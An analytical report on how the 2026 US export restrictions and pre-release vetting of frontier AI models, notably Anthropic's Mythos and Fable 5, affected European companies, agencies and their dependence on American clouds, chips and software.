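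Europe's head start may be short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and it warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the three months that ENISA waited used up between a quarter and a half of the head start. But Anthropic has an interest in its model appearing exceptional, and not everyone accepted that Mythos was so far ahead. Joshua Marpet, a security consultant quoted in CPO Magazine, said that GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public, reportedly matched it. European companies waiting for Mythos could use GPT-5.5 or Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic was selling, built on its public models.

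European companies without access to Mythos also benefited when their suppliers had it. A bank in Milan, for example, runs largely on products from firms such as Microsoft and Cisco and on the open-source Linux system. When those suppliers use Mythos to find a flaw and publish a patch, the bank gets the patch too. But no American partner will check the payment software that the bank wrote itself, or the control system that a regional supplier built for a water company in Brittany. Patches also carry a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was repaired, then look for organisations that have not yet updated. European customers therefore have to install patches more quickly as American suppliers speed up their releases.

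Europe mostly responded by preparing and negotiating. At a meeting that spring, the EU's banks were told they should drastically increase their cybersecurity spending. JPMorganChase, which competes with many of them, had been scanning its own systems with Mythos Preview since April. The Commission held what Regnier called "several productive meetings" with Anthropic, and OpenAI promised EU bodies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised security model.

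ENISA's access to the model helps banks and utilities only indirectly, because the agency advises governments and EU institutions and does not maintain other people's software. It can learn what such a model finds and warn those at risk. Uzair Gadit, who runs the security firm Secure.com, thought defenders learned faster from direct testing than from second-hand reports. Marpet wondered whether ENISA would use the model to test products certified, or awaiting certification, under EU cybersecurity law. That would reach many more companies than an agency trying out the model for itself, but ENISA would need the right to use it that way, and the two sides had been negotiating the extent of its use.

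### Thirty days for the government, then the partners

American officials had been examining new models before release for some time. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share theirs with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models. On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its larger Glasswing programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which defined this practice more clearly.

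The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, uses classified tests to measure a model's cyber abilities. If they exceed a threshold, the NSA's director designates the model a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it and the government have chosen together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the shorter period helped win over the industry, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026).

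The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not from the public release, as many press accounts suggested. It does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. If a developer hands over a covered model on 1 March, its trusted partners could have it by the 31st. A Danish insurer that is not a partner would have to wait for the general release, which could come in April, the following year or never. Just Security points out that the order also doesn't define a trusted partner.

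Section 2 of Trump's order instructs the federal cybersecurity agency to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The order never mentions allied countries. Without such help, a savings bank in Saxony has to persuade an American company, and perhaps the White House as well, to give it access.

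The order left the details to a "voluntary framework", due by 1 August. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that nobody had yet defined a covered frontier model. Officials finished the framework in early August and went through it with staff from the large technology companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most public information about its scope comes from *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three people familiar with the policy. They said the framework would concentrate on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

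This exemption lets a company in Lyon download an American open-weight model at the same moment as one in Texas. But the open models of August 2026 could not do everything the best closed ones could, so Europeans were sure of immediate access only to the models that mattered less for security.

The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) asked about it in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what this left unsettled, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. ENISA had received Mythos 5 a month earlier, so either sharing with foreign public bodies was not completely barred or someone had made an exception. European officials have no document they can consult to learn more about the rule.

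### Who is a trusted partner?

In April Anthropic alone decided who joined Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same for its programme, Daybreak. By July both needed the government's approval for their lists, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). CNBC's two sources said that, under a programme called Gold Eagle, the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both statements could be true if developers are free to stay out of the programme but have to accept the government's choices once they join.

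By September, membership in the US trusted partner programme was among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, and companies were struggling to find out how it worked. The law firm A&O Shearman had noted in June that the order contained no criteria, and it advised clients to approach the relevant agencies early and present themselves as suitable partners. This advice is much more useful to a multinational with an office in Washington than to a hospital group in Porto, which cannot find out whether being Portuguese counts against it.

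OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under this arrangement. On 26 June, two weeks after the June directive, the company announced only a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the model was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the government had vetted the organisations and that OpenAI did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

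It is not known whether any of those first partners was European. The fullest account of the episode, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), names none of them. Unlike the restriction on Anthropic's models, this one did not depend on nationality. An American company outside the group had to wait the same twelve days for clearance as a French one. A twelve-day delay is a nuisance at most for an ordinary business customer. It would matter more if the next model stayed with the partners for six months, which nothing in the order would prevent.

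### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration's steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Officials set the standards a model has to meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, also wrote the October list of open questions, so both pieces give one critic's view. But the law firm Ropes & Gray had already concluded in June, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that the order was voluntary in form but built a substantial apparatus for reviewing models before release.

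Under section 3(c) of the order, however, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A developer who ignores the review breaks no law. Just Security argues that Trump could not have made the review compulsory even if he had wanted to, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it and the courts would have stopped him.

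However, the disclaimer covers only section 3, while section 5 preserves all the powers that departments already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Lutnick therefore did not breach the order when he used that power against Anthropic ten days later, although Conner calls the order and his action a stark contradiction. A developer can release a model without asking anyone, but the Commerce Department can demand a licence for every foreign user that same evening. Few companies would want to take that risk with a product they had spent a year building.

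OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence that the threat works. It held back a finished model and complained publicly about doing so, which would be odd if it considered the review optional. But fear of the Commerce Department may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI may have wanted a review process even if it disliked this one. Before the June directive, Just Security argued that large developers might welcome such a scheme, since government approval makes them look responsible and smaller competitors would struggle to get it. An OpenAI executive had also told Politico that the company would press for compulsory evaluations, because no single laboratory should make such decisions by itself.

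Conner's description would be wrong if a large developer declined the review, released its model and got no response from Washington. The Congressional Research Service treats refusal as a real possibility and a weakness of the voluntary design, but no developer of a leading closed model is known to have refused since the June directive. Until one does, "licensing in practice" seems a fair name for how the best closed American models reached the public in the summer of 2026, even though the law does not provide for licensing.

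European customers might be better off with ordinary export licensing, because its rules are at least public. The trusted partner programme's list and framework are both secret. A European company left out of the programme can't tell whether the developer or the government excluded it, and has no procedure for challenging the decision in either case.

### The White House Accord and the autumn

On 29 September the heads of leading American AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala,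 2026) both report that they promised to monitor their frontier systems internally, submit to outside audits and have their boards oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The promises have no legal force.

These commitments concern how a company supervises itself and do not change how it chooses its first customers. Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments was still open two weeks after the signing. The accord might help Europeans indirectly if outside audits reassured officials enough to shorten the restricted stage, but the companies did not promise that. The White House was also considering making the commitments binding, which would give the audits legal force but might not add anything about foreign customers.

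The gap persisted with newer models too. When ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5.1, which the agency was not yet allowed to use. If an agency negotiates for three months over each version while its supplier releases the next, it will usually be testing the previous model. Europe's banks and utilities would then base their preparations for attacks on what that older model could find.

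## What did the June 2026 cut-off cost European companies?

No one has published an estimate of what European companies lost while Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 switched off. The business associations that protested described disruption but did not measure it, and later surveys covered companies' dependence on American technology rather than their losses. Most companies probably lost little, because they had been able to use Fable 5 for only three working days before it was switched off, and the older models they had used the week before still worked. Companies that defend computer networks may have lost more, but their losses are harder to judge.

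### Who reported a loss

Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), and says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. Neither figure shows how many Europeans had started using Fable 5 by 12 June. Anthropic could work that out from its records, and any serious estimate of the damage would have to start with that number.

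Software companies that build products on American models were the most obviously exposed. The usual example is Lovable, a Swedish company whose service writes software from a customer's description. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary published a week after the order, mentions Lovable to show that American laboratories need foreign customers, but reports no loss at the company. In *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, Sascha Böhr, who runs the AI start-up nuwacom in Koblenz, called AI "strategic infrastructure" and asked for more public funding, but didn't mention any disruption at his own company.

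The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), which represents more than 2,500 studios, went further, stating that games developers had suddenly lost models used for prototyping, translation, testing and creating content, and had to adapt overnight. It named no studio and gave no figures. Steininger (2026), in *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action*, reported the statement on 16 June, a week after Fable 5 came out, so the list of uses probably describes AI tools in general better than it describes Fable 5. The federation admitted that it needed more comparable data on which models its studios depend on. It asked the European Commission for an immediate impact assessment of the games, creative and technology sectors, with a focus on small companies. The Commission was already looking at the implications for EU users, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,'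 EU Commission warns* (2026), but no figures from either exercise seem to have appeared.

Large industrial companies were better placed because many of them use several suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens, Renault and Orange all use models from Europe, the United States and China. Siemens, for example, runs the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Raconteur does not report an interruption at any of the three companies. An interruption would be hard to detect in company accounts, since the shutdown was brief and Anthropic's older models worked throughout. Share prices would be hardly more useful, because many other things affect them in the same fortnight.

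There is even less public evidence on banks and consultancies. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, who also runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of an American cut-off until it happened. He was talking about dependence in general and did not mention a delayed or cancelled project.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, made the best-known claim about research groups and hospitals. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes him as saying that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been "piloting it". Carns named none of them, and he described only trials. An interrupted trial can waste money and staff time, but that is a much smaller loss than a hospital system that stops working. Still, the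 British government valued access enough to request an exemption, which Washington refused, according to DW.

Anthropic confirmed the exclusion of only one group, its foreign employees, and did not say how many were European. European staff at other American companies lost Fable 5 at the same time as their American colleagues. Some of them later had an advantage over people working for European companies, because Lutnick's partial relaxation of 26 June covered the foreign employees of listed American organisations. For example, a Dutch engineer at a listed American power company could have used Mythos 5 when a Dutch power company could not.

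The claim by ESET, a Slovak cybersecurity company, that critical systems across Europe "just… stopped" overnight deserves little weight. ESET made the claim on Facebook on 13 June, and *A survey by the ifo Institute shows high awareness of the risk* (Kiara, 2026), an article written with the help of AI, repeats it without identifying a system. According to AI Frontiers, leading American models were not yet deeply embedded in Europe's public administration or critical infrastructure. Few operators would have connected a power grid or a hospital ward to a model within three days of its release. The most specific claim of harm came from an American company, Legion LegalTech, in its lawsuit against the Commerce Department.

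### How the loss of a model spreads through a company

Suppose a Danish company sells software that helps insurers process claims. Its employees use Fable 5 in a chat window, and the software sends some requests to the same model. When Anthropic switches the model off, the employees notice first. They can switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that remained available, and keep working, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

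The software needs more attention. It reaches the model through an API, and each request names a model. If that model is no longer available, the request fails unless the company has programmed a substitute. The insurers may then see an error in a product they had never associated with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such connections in internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code management systems, and then to disable or reroute them. A connection can also run through another supplier's service, and the Danish company then has to ask that supplier which model it uses.

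Some companies may have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it. Developers can often set software to use the newest version of a model automatically. A product with that setting could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and failed on 12 June, while a product kept on Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected. Greenberg Traurig therefore told companies to check the aliases, or general names, their software uses to request a model, and the rules for what happens when a request fails, in both test systems and finished products.

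A company may be able to replace the model quickly but not be free to use the replacement at once. The Danish company might have promised its customers that it would process their data only with particular suppliers, or that it would test any new model before using it on real claims. A regulator might also require checks. Greenberg Traurig listed customer commitments, limits on handling data, validation procedures and sector rules as things to review before switching. The company may have to repeat this work when the original model returns. Fable 5 had a new filter, so test results from early June no longer described it exactly.

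Few companies can have borne this cost in full in June. A company that needs weeks to validate a model could not have validated Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the cut-off, so it was probably still using an older one. If the order had covered a model released a year earlier, it would have done the most harm to regulated companies that had tested the model properly.

Nationality checks would have been the most awkward task. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which users, business units and countries had access to the restricted models. While the models were off for everyone, European companies had no users to check. The checks would matter if Washington restored a model to only some people, or if the Danish company's engineers worked as contractors inside an American customer's systems. EGDF complained that European companies had been shut out even though some of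 them employ American citizens. Citizenship might not have helped those employees in Europe, because the order also applied to any destination outside the United States.

For most European users, compliance therefore consisted of an inventory, a change of settings and some legal advice. Greenberg Traurig also suggested recording when access ended and which substitute replaced the model. Nobody has added up the cost. Because Anthropic had shut off the models itself, a European customer was unlikely to use them unlawfully by accident, and the inventory was useful mainly as preparation for another order.

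### The case that the cost was small

Three days after the order, *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, predicted a limited immediate economic effect. It argued that the models had only just appeared and that probably no European company had built its entire business on them. A company could still lose a week's work without depending on one model for its survival. But the models' recent release also limited these smaller losses, because anything that ran on Fable 5 on 12 June had either run on something else on 8 June or had not existed yet.

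AI Frontiers expected the loss to be modest because European companies had substitutes. It argued that few tasks in the European economy, outside some kinds of cyber defence, required the most capable Anthropic models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and free of export controls, and open models were only months behind. Businesses often choose a cheaper Chinese model over a leading American one because it is good enough for the task. AI Frontiers expected the loss to grow only if the restriction lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened. It also correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order barred foreign staff whom the American laboratories needed to develop their models.

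On this view, a company lost the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model for the length of the shutdown, plus the time spent switching. If Fable 5 made a firm's 20 developers 5 per cent more productive than the model they went back to, the firm would have lost the equivalent of 12 days of one developer's work over the 12 working days between 15 and 30 June. If two developers also spent three days each repairing connections, the total would be 18 days. The 5 per cent is invented for the example, and the true figure is unknown. If it were 15 per cent, the total would be 42 working days, or about two months of one person's time.

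European companies did not fall behind American ones, at least with Fable 5. A commentary from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, points out that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Britain. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order to foreigners alone, Europe would have been worse off, because American competitors would have kept the better tool.

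The broad economic data are consistent with a small cost but can't prove it. The ifo Institute's *ifo Business Climate Rises (August 2026)* (2026) gives monthly results from a survey of German companies, in which a higher number means a better mood. For service companies, which include many heavy users of software, the index rose from -6.8 in May to -5.0 in June, -4.4 in July and -2.1 in August. The index would presumably have shown an economy-wide collapse of digital services, but it would not show a few thousand companies losing a few days of work.

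### Cyber defence

Cybersecurity executives replied that the order had done immediate harm. In an open letter to the US government, they wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, and DW later counted more than 170. The signatories know cybersecurity, where a short delay can be harmful.

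But in the same letter, the signatories say that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that security teams use several others for this every day. They needed this point to argue that the order was unjustified. It also implies that defenders who lost Mythos still had other tools, and so lost only part of their ability to find flaws.

European defenders also had less access to lose than American ones. Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of this work for ordinary customers, and few European organisations had Mythos 5, since Anthropic had announced the expansion of Project Glasswing only ten days before the order. The shutdown probably prolonged the wait for most of the Europeans due to join. Any who had already started scanning their systems had to stop, and may have had to wait beyond 30 June to resume. It is not known how many flaws stayed open as a result.

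Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that "Europe is better off without these models" because they created serious cyber risks and had insufficient safeguards (quoted in AI Frontiers). The shutdown removed a possible tool for attackers, but it also removed a tool for defenders and did not affect other models with similar abilities. Salla did not think it made Europe secure. She warned against building Europe's technology on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

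### Political risk in investment plans

The shutdown may have harmed companies more by changing their plans than by interrupting their work in June. A company choosing an American model now has to allow for the risk that Washington might withdraw it. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that customers had come to see digital sovereignty as "a business continuity and strategic risk question". He has a commercial interest in that view, since UpCloud sells an alternative to the American clouds. EGDF feared that a sudden loss of tools could disrupt small studios' hiring plans and reduce their investors' confidence, but it gave no example of an investor who had withdrawn.

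The best data on this come from an ifo Institute survey of 5,600 German companies in July, after the models had returned. According to Kiara's summary, only 32 per cent considered their dependence on American digital services very risky. Of the companies that were aware of the risks, 42 per cent planned no countermeasures. Those that did act preferred cheap steps, such as moving to a European or open-source product, and rarely made large changes to infrastructure. The summary gives no comparable figures from before June, so we can't tell from it how many companies the shutdown had alarmed.

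*Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), a survey that the German digital industry association Bitkom published in November for the federal government's digital summit, reports that 96 per cent of companies would prefer to use AI from Germany and that American AI was losing favour. Companies often buy something other than what they say they prefer. Research by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, found that 43 per cent of British organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. Experts who spoke to Raconteur described most European businesses in much the same way. Raconteur also reported a concern that companies worried about sovereignty might put off adopting new technology altogether. That delay would be a loss caused by the shutdown, but accounts of interrupted services would omit it because these companies would have no service to interrupt.

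Other companies will instead spend money on backup arrangements. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that business continuity plans should start to allow for AI models becoming unavailable. To follow that advice properly, a company has to keep its software working with a second supplier's model and test both whenever either one changes. This costs money every year, whether or not the US government restricts another model.

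## How much does Europe depend on American models, clouds and chips?

A second supplier's model is a poor backup if it runs on the same American cloud as the first. Three American companies have about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and American vendors receive about 80 per cent of what European businesses spend on software and cloud services. Europe also imports about 90 per cent of its advanced chips.

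These shares measure dependence, but vulnerability also depends on how quickly a buyer could find a substitute. A law firm that buys all its office chairs from one American maker is hardly vulnerable, since its old chairs would keep working and other companies sell chairs. But a hospital that keeps its patient records in one supplier's online system could be in trouble within hours if it lost access.

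### The shares, layer by layer

*European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament by Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte (2025), is the source of the 90 per cent figure for chips, which covers imports from all countries, not only the United States. Europe and the United States both depend on Asia for 75 to 90 per cent of chip production, according to Timmers (2022) in *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe*. An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan may therefore be recorded as an Asian import, although an American company designed it and American export law applies to it. Import figures thus do not show how much control Washington has over AI chips, and they leave out the chips already in European data centres.

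Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), the usual source on cloud services, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the European market and all European providers together hold 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues put the European share at 13 per cent.

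Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), which Amazon Web Services commissioned, points out that Synergy does not publish its data or method and seems to leave out software sold as an online service. Amazon has an interest in making the market look open, but both objections are fair. Synergy valued the European market at €61 billion in 2024, while the Statista figures that Copenhagen Economics prefers put it at about €147 billion. Synergy's 70 per cent may therefore apply to less than half of what others call the cloud. But including online software would not necessarily raise Europe's share, because American vendors are strong in that market too.

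The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) states that European companies do not own most of the data centres in Europe, but gives no percentage.

American providers had 70 to 100 per cent of most of the markets that Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues examined, which included generative AI. They also list AI platforms among the layers that American companies dominate. Schaefer (2026), in *How the EU became a digital colony*, calls Europe's share of AI computing power and models marginal. Market shares based on sales miss open-weight models, which a company can run without paying the developer. They can also miss a model built into another product, because the customer pays the software vendor and may not know whose model it is.

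The study reports who governs developer tools but not how many Europeans use them. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is under American governance. So are Docker, which packages programs to run on different servers, and the major programming frameworks. Some of these would be easier to withdraw than others. A company can lose its GitHub account overnight, but it keeps any open-source tool it has already downloaded.

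The main figure for applications is the 80 per cent of European business spending on software and cloud services that goes to American companies. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues also cite an estimate by the consultancy Asterès that this dependence costs Europe €264 billion a year. The 80 per cent figure excludes spending by governments and households. It also overlaps with Synergy's cloud figure, so the two should not be added together.

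The American share of public software procurement depends heavily on whether one counts the companies that win tenders or the vendors named in the tender documents. American companies were among the winners in 18 per cent of software tenders, no more often than French ones. But many winners are consultancies that install other companies' products, so a ministry that hires a French contractor may still get American software. When the consultancy Compass Lexecon counted the vendors named, Microsoft accounted for 88 per cent of the mentions in 2023 and 89 per cent in 2024.

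### Where "over 80 per cent" comes from

European politicians often cite another figure of 80 per cent, which probably comes from the Digital Dependence Index. In its 2025 report, the European Parliament's industry committee stated, without giving a source, that the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023) had made almost the same claim, but about "foreign countries". The nearest footnote in that report, attached to the next sentence, cites Timmers, who had given the figure without a footnote, beside a chart from the index.

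Mayer and Lu (2022), in *Digital Autonomy?*, used the index and 2019 data to score 23 countries from 0 (self-sufficient) to 1 (wholly dependent). A country's score is the average of its scores for hardware, software and intellectual property. The hardware and software scores combine the share of imports in trade with foreign companies' share of markets such as smartphones, operating systems, search engines and social media. The intellectual property score is based on the share of digital patents that foreign companies own. Germany scored 0.82, France 0.84, Italy 0.86 and Estonia 0.80. The index included no other EU members.

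Germany's score of 0.82 combines several measures of dependence, including patents, so it does not mean that Germany buys 82 per cent of its digital products abroad. Patents raised the overall scores. Across the 23 countries, dependence averaged 0.92 for patents but only 0.68 for trade in digital goods and services, the measure closest to what most people would understand by "products and services".

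The index also treats each country separately. CASSIS, the research centre at the University of Bonn that publishes it, counts technology as foreign-controlled if a foreign company owns it or if it is produced and operated abroad, so German software is foreign in France. When the Parliament's committee replaced "foreign" with "non-EU", it wrongly counted trade among EU members as dependence on outsiders. The index also counts Chinese equipment as foreign, so it doesn't measure dependence on the United States alone. It has no separate indicator for cloud services or AI models.

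Mayer and Lu label any score above 0.75 "high vulnerability", a category that also includes Japan and India, at 0.80 each. They take the term "vulnerability" from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who used it for the harm a country would still suffer after changing its policies in response to an outside shock. But the index is made up of import, market and patent shares, which don't measure how long a replacement would take or what it would cost, so the data don't fully support the label.

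The centre plans to update the index and extend it to more than 50 countries, according to the University of Bonn's *Pinpointing Europe’s Digital Dependencies* (2026). Until then, American vendors' 80 per cent share of business software and cloud spending is the more useful figure, because it measures purchases and shows which country receives the money.

### Who uses AI, and who could switch?

In a survey by Strand Partners for Amazon Web Services, 54 per cent of European businesses said they had adopted AI, up more than 21 percentage points from the 2024 edition. Copenhagen Economics, which reports the result, adds that 62 per cent called adoption a priority. Amazon sells AI services, so it has reason to welcome a high number. The survey figure also counts a company with a few chatbot accounts the same as one whose product would stop working without a model.

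About 96 per cent of companies in Germany import digital technology or services, according to a 2025 analysis by the industry association Bitkom, cited by the trade fair POWTECH TECHNOPHARM (2026). That category covers anything from laptops to control systems, so the figure is bound to be high. The analysis does not identify the companies' AI suppliers. Large groups that use several suppliers, such as Siemens and Renault, have more engineers to manage them than a company with 30 employees does.

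The number of companies that could switch is even harder to establish. AIDAQ's *Large majority wants digital technology, software and services from Europe* reports a Bitkom survey in which 55 per cent of people in Germany found switching too much effort, but the survey covered the public, not companies. Myra Security's *State of Digital Sovereignty 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,500 German IT decision-makers. Myra, which sells security services, concluded that digital independence would remain "a pipe dream" until price, performance and political will came together. Both surveys are useful measures of willingness to switch, but a survey of ability would have to ask when each company last ran its product on another supplier's system and how long the change took.

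Public tenders offer some indirect evidence of barriers to switching. Compass Lexecon examined 189 that mentioned Microsoft. Of the 52 software tenders among them with a stated duration, 37 ran for at least three years. Several tenders for other companies' software required it to work with Microsoft's. In its *Testimony before the European Parliament’s Internal Market Committee*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, blames bundling and other anti-competitive practices for similar barriers in the cloud market. Customers can also become locked in without any unfair conduct, because their staff and other software have adapted to one product. Munich's city administration used the open-source system Linux for about a decade, then decided in 2017 to return to Windows, reportedly because of usability problems and political pressure.

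Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues rated switching costs at 4 on a scale where 5 means virtually no alternatives or very high technical barriers. They based this judgement mainly on companies that use a large cloud provider's wider set of services. A company that only sends text to a model and receives text back can switch much more easily. Its engineers may be able to redirect the requests in an afternoon, although testing can take longer. Europe may depend on American models as much as it does on American clouds, but dependence on models leaves most companies less vulnerable.

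### An American model in Frankfurt

Suppose a software company in Leipzig sells a program that schedules repairs for heating engineers. The program and its customer database run on an American cloud provider's servers in Frankfurt. When an engineer dictates a note, the program sends it to an American model that the same provider runs in the same data centre. The company stores its code on GitHub. All its customers are German, and their data never leave Germany.

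| Layer | What an American order could stop | How soon | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to the company's requests | Within hours | Scheduling, but not the dictated notes |
| Cloud account | The program and access to its database | Within hours, if the provider gets no transition period | Only what the company can restart elsewhere from its own backups |
| GitHub account | Access to the shared code and its change history | Within hours | The running program and copies of the code on employees' computers |
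| Chips in Frankfurt | New deliveries and perhaps technical support | Months or years before customers notice | The chips already installed |

Anthropic switched off both of its models within five hours of receiving the June directive, which sets a precedent for how quickly a European company could lose access to an American model. A German company could not have kept access by using a copy hosted in Frankfurt, because the directive applied to foreign users everywhere.

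An order against the cloud account would do far more damage, but it would need a different legal basis, because BIS does not normally treat remote computing as an export. American sanctions are more likely to be used, since they can forbid a company to serve named customers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) considers a large or lasting cut-off of cloud hosting and office software unlikely. The Leipzig company could prepare for one by keeping an up-to-date backup with another provider and practising a restart, but if its program relies on the American provider's own database and login services, it may have to rewrite parts of it first.

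Hosting in Frankfurt shortens the distance data travel, and the service can be designed to keep running if a transatlantic cable breaks. But under the American CLOUD Act, data that an American company stores in Europe remain subject to American jurisdiction. A European customer can make its data harder for others to read by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but this does not stop the provider from closing the customer's account. The French AI and Digital Council concluded that hosting in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services, though it might give France some leverage in negotiations.

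Changing who operates the service gives more protection. In France, a company with majority European ownership runs the S3NS cloud on Google's technology and controls its encryption keys, access and user identities. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues conclude that the CLOUD Act does not apply to it. The American government could still order Google to stop supplying updates or new software. The service would then probably decline gradually rather than shut down overnight, which would give customers time to move.

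### Are public services still insulated?

In June AI Frontiers argued that Europe had "a narrow window of insulation" because leading American models, unlike American clouds, were not yet deeply embedded in public administration or critical infrastructure. It gave no figures, but public institutions have moved to the cloud more slowly than companies, which supports the argument. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues note that keeping outdated systems can reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

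This insulation applies only to models. Public administrations rely heavily on Microsoft's and Google's office software. Hospitals often buy electronic health record and administrative systems from American companies such as Epic and Oracle. Many of the platforms that energy networks use for monitoring and forecasting come from American suppliers, including GE and IBM, or depend on foreign clouds. In October 2025 a technical failure at Amazon Web Services knocked services offline, from banks to smart beds. A political order could have similar effects even if it did not cover AI models.

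A list of suppliers doesn't show which systems would fail if those suppliers withdrew their services. A controller inside a power station may run for years without contacting its manufacturer, but an online trading platform stops as soon as its host does. To find out how vulnerable a grid is, its operator would have to disconnect the foreign services in a test and see what still worked.

Insulation from a loss of American models is also likely to shrink, so the claim of insulation, though reasonable for June 2026, is a poor basis for planning. The French AI and Digital Council wrote in June that European companies and public administrations were preparing to deploy AI on a mass scale and investing heavily in it. Some of this deployment will happen without a separate decision to buy a model, because vendors can add AI functions to office software that an agency already uses. Clerks may come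 to rely on those functions before anyone in the agency has considered what would happen without them.

### What American companies need from Europe

American companies would lose a great deal of money without European customers. By Synergy's estimates, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the European cloud market, which works out to about €43 billion a year in revenue. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues report that European companies' technology spending finances around 2 million jobs in the United States. They present this as a loss to Europe, but the spending also gives American companies, and the politicians who represent their workers, a reason to keep the market open.

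ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, argues in *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy* that dependence is mutual because the EU exports technology other countries cannot easily replace, and that this gives the EU some protection against sudden political restrictions. ECIPE has also pointed to the EU's €129 billion surplus in computer services in 2021. That surplus is weak evidence of European strength, because Europe's trade statistics include the business of American technology companies in Ireland, where they have a disproportionately large presence. Researchers at the University of Bonn found that without those companies, the EU would have had a digital trade deficit of more than $350 billion between 2022 and 2024.

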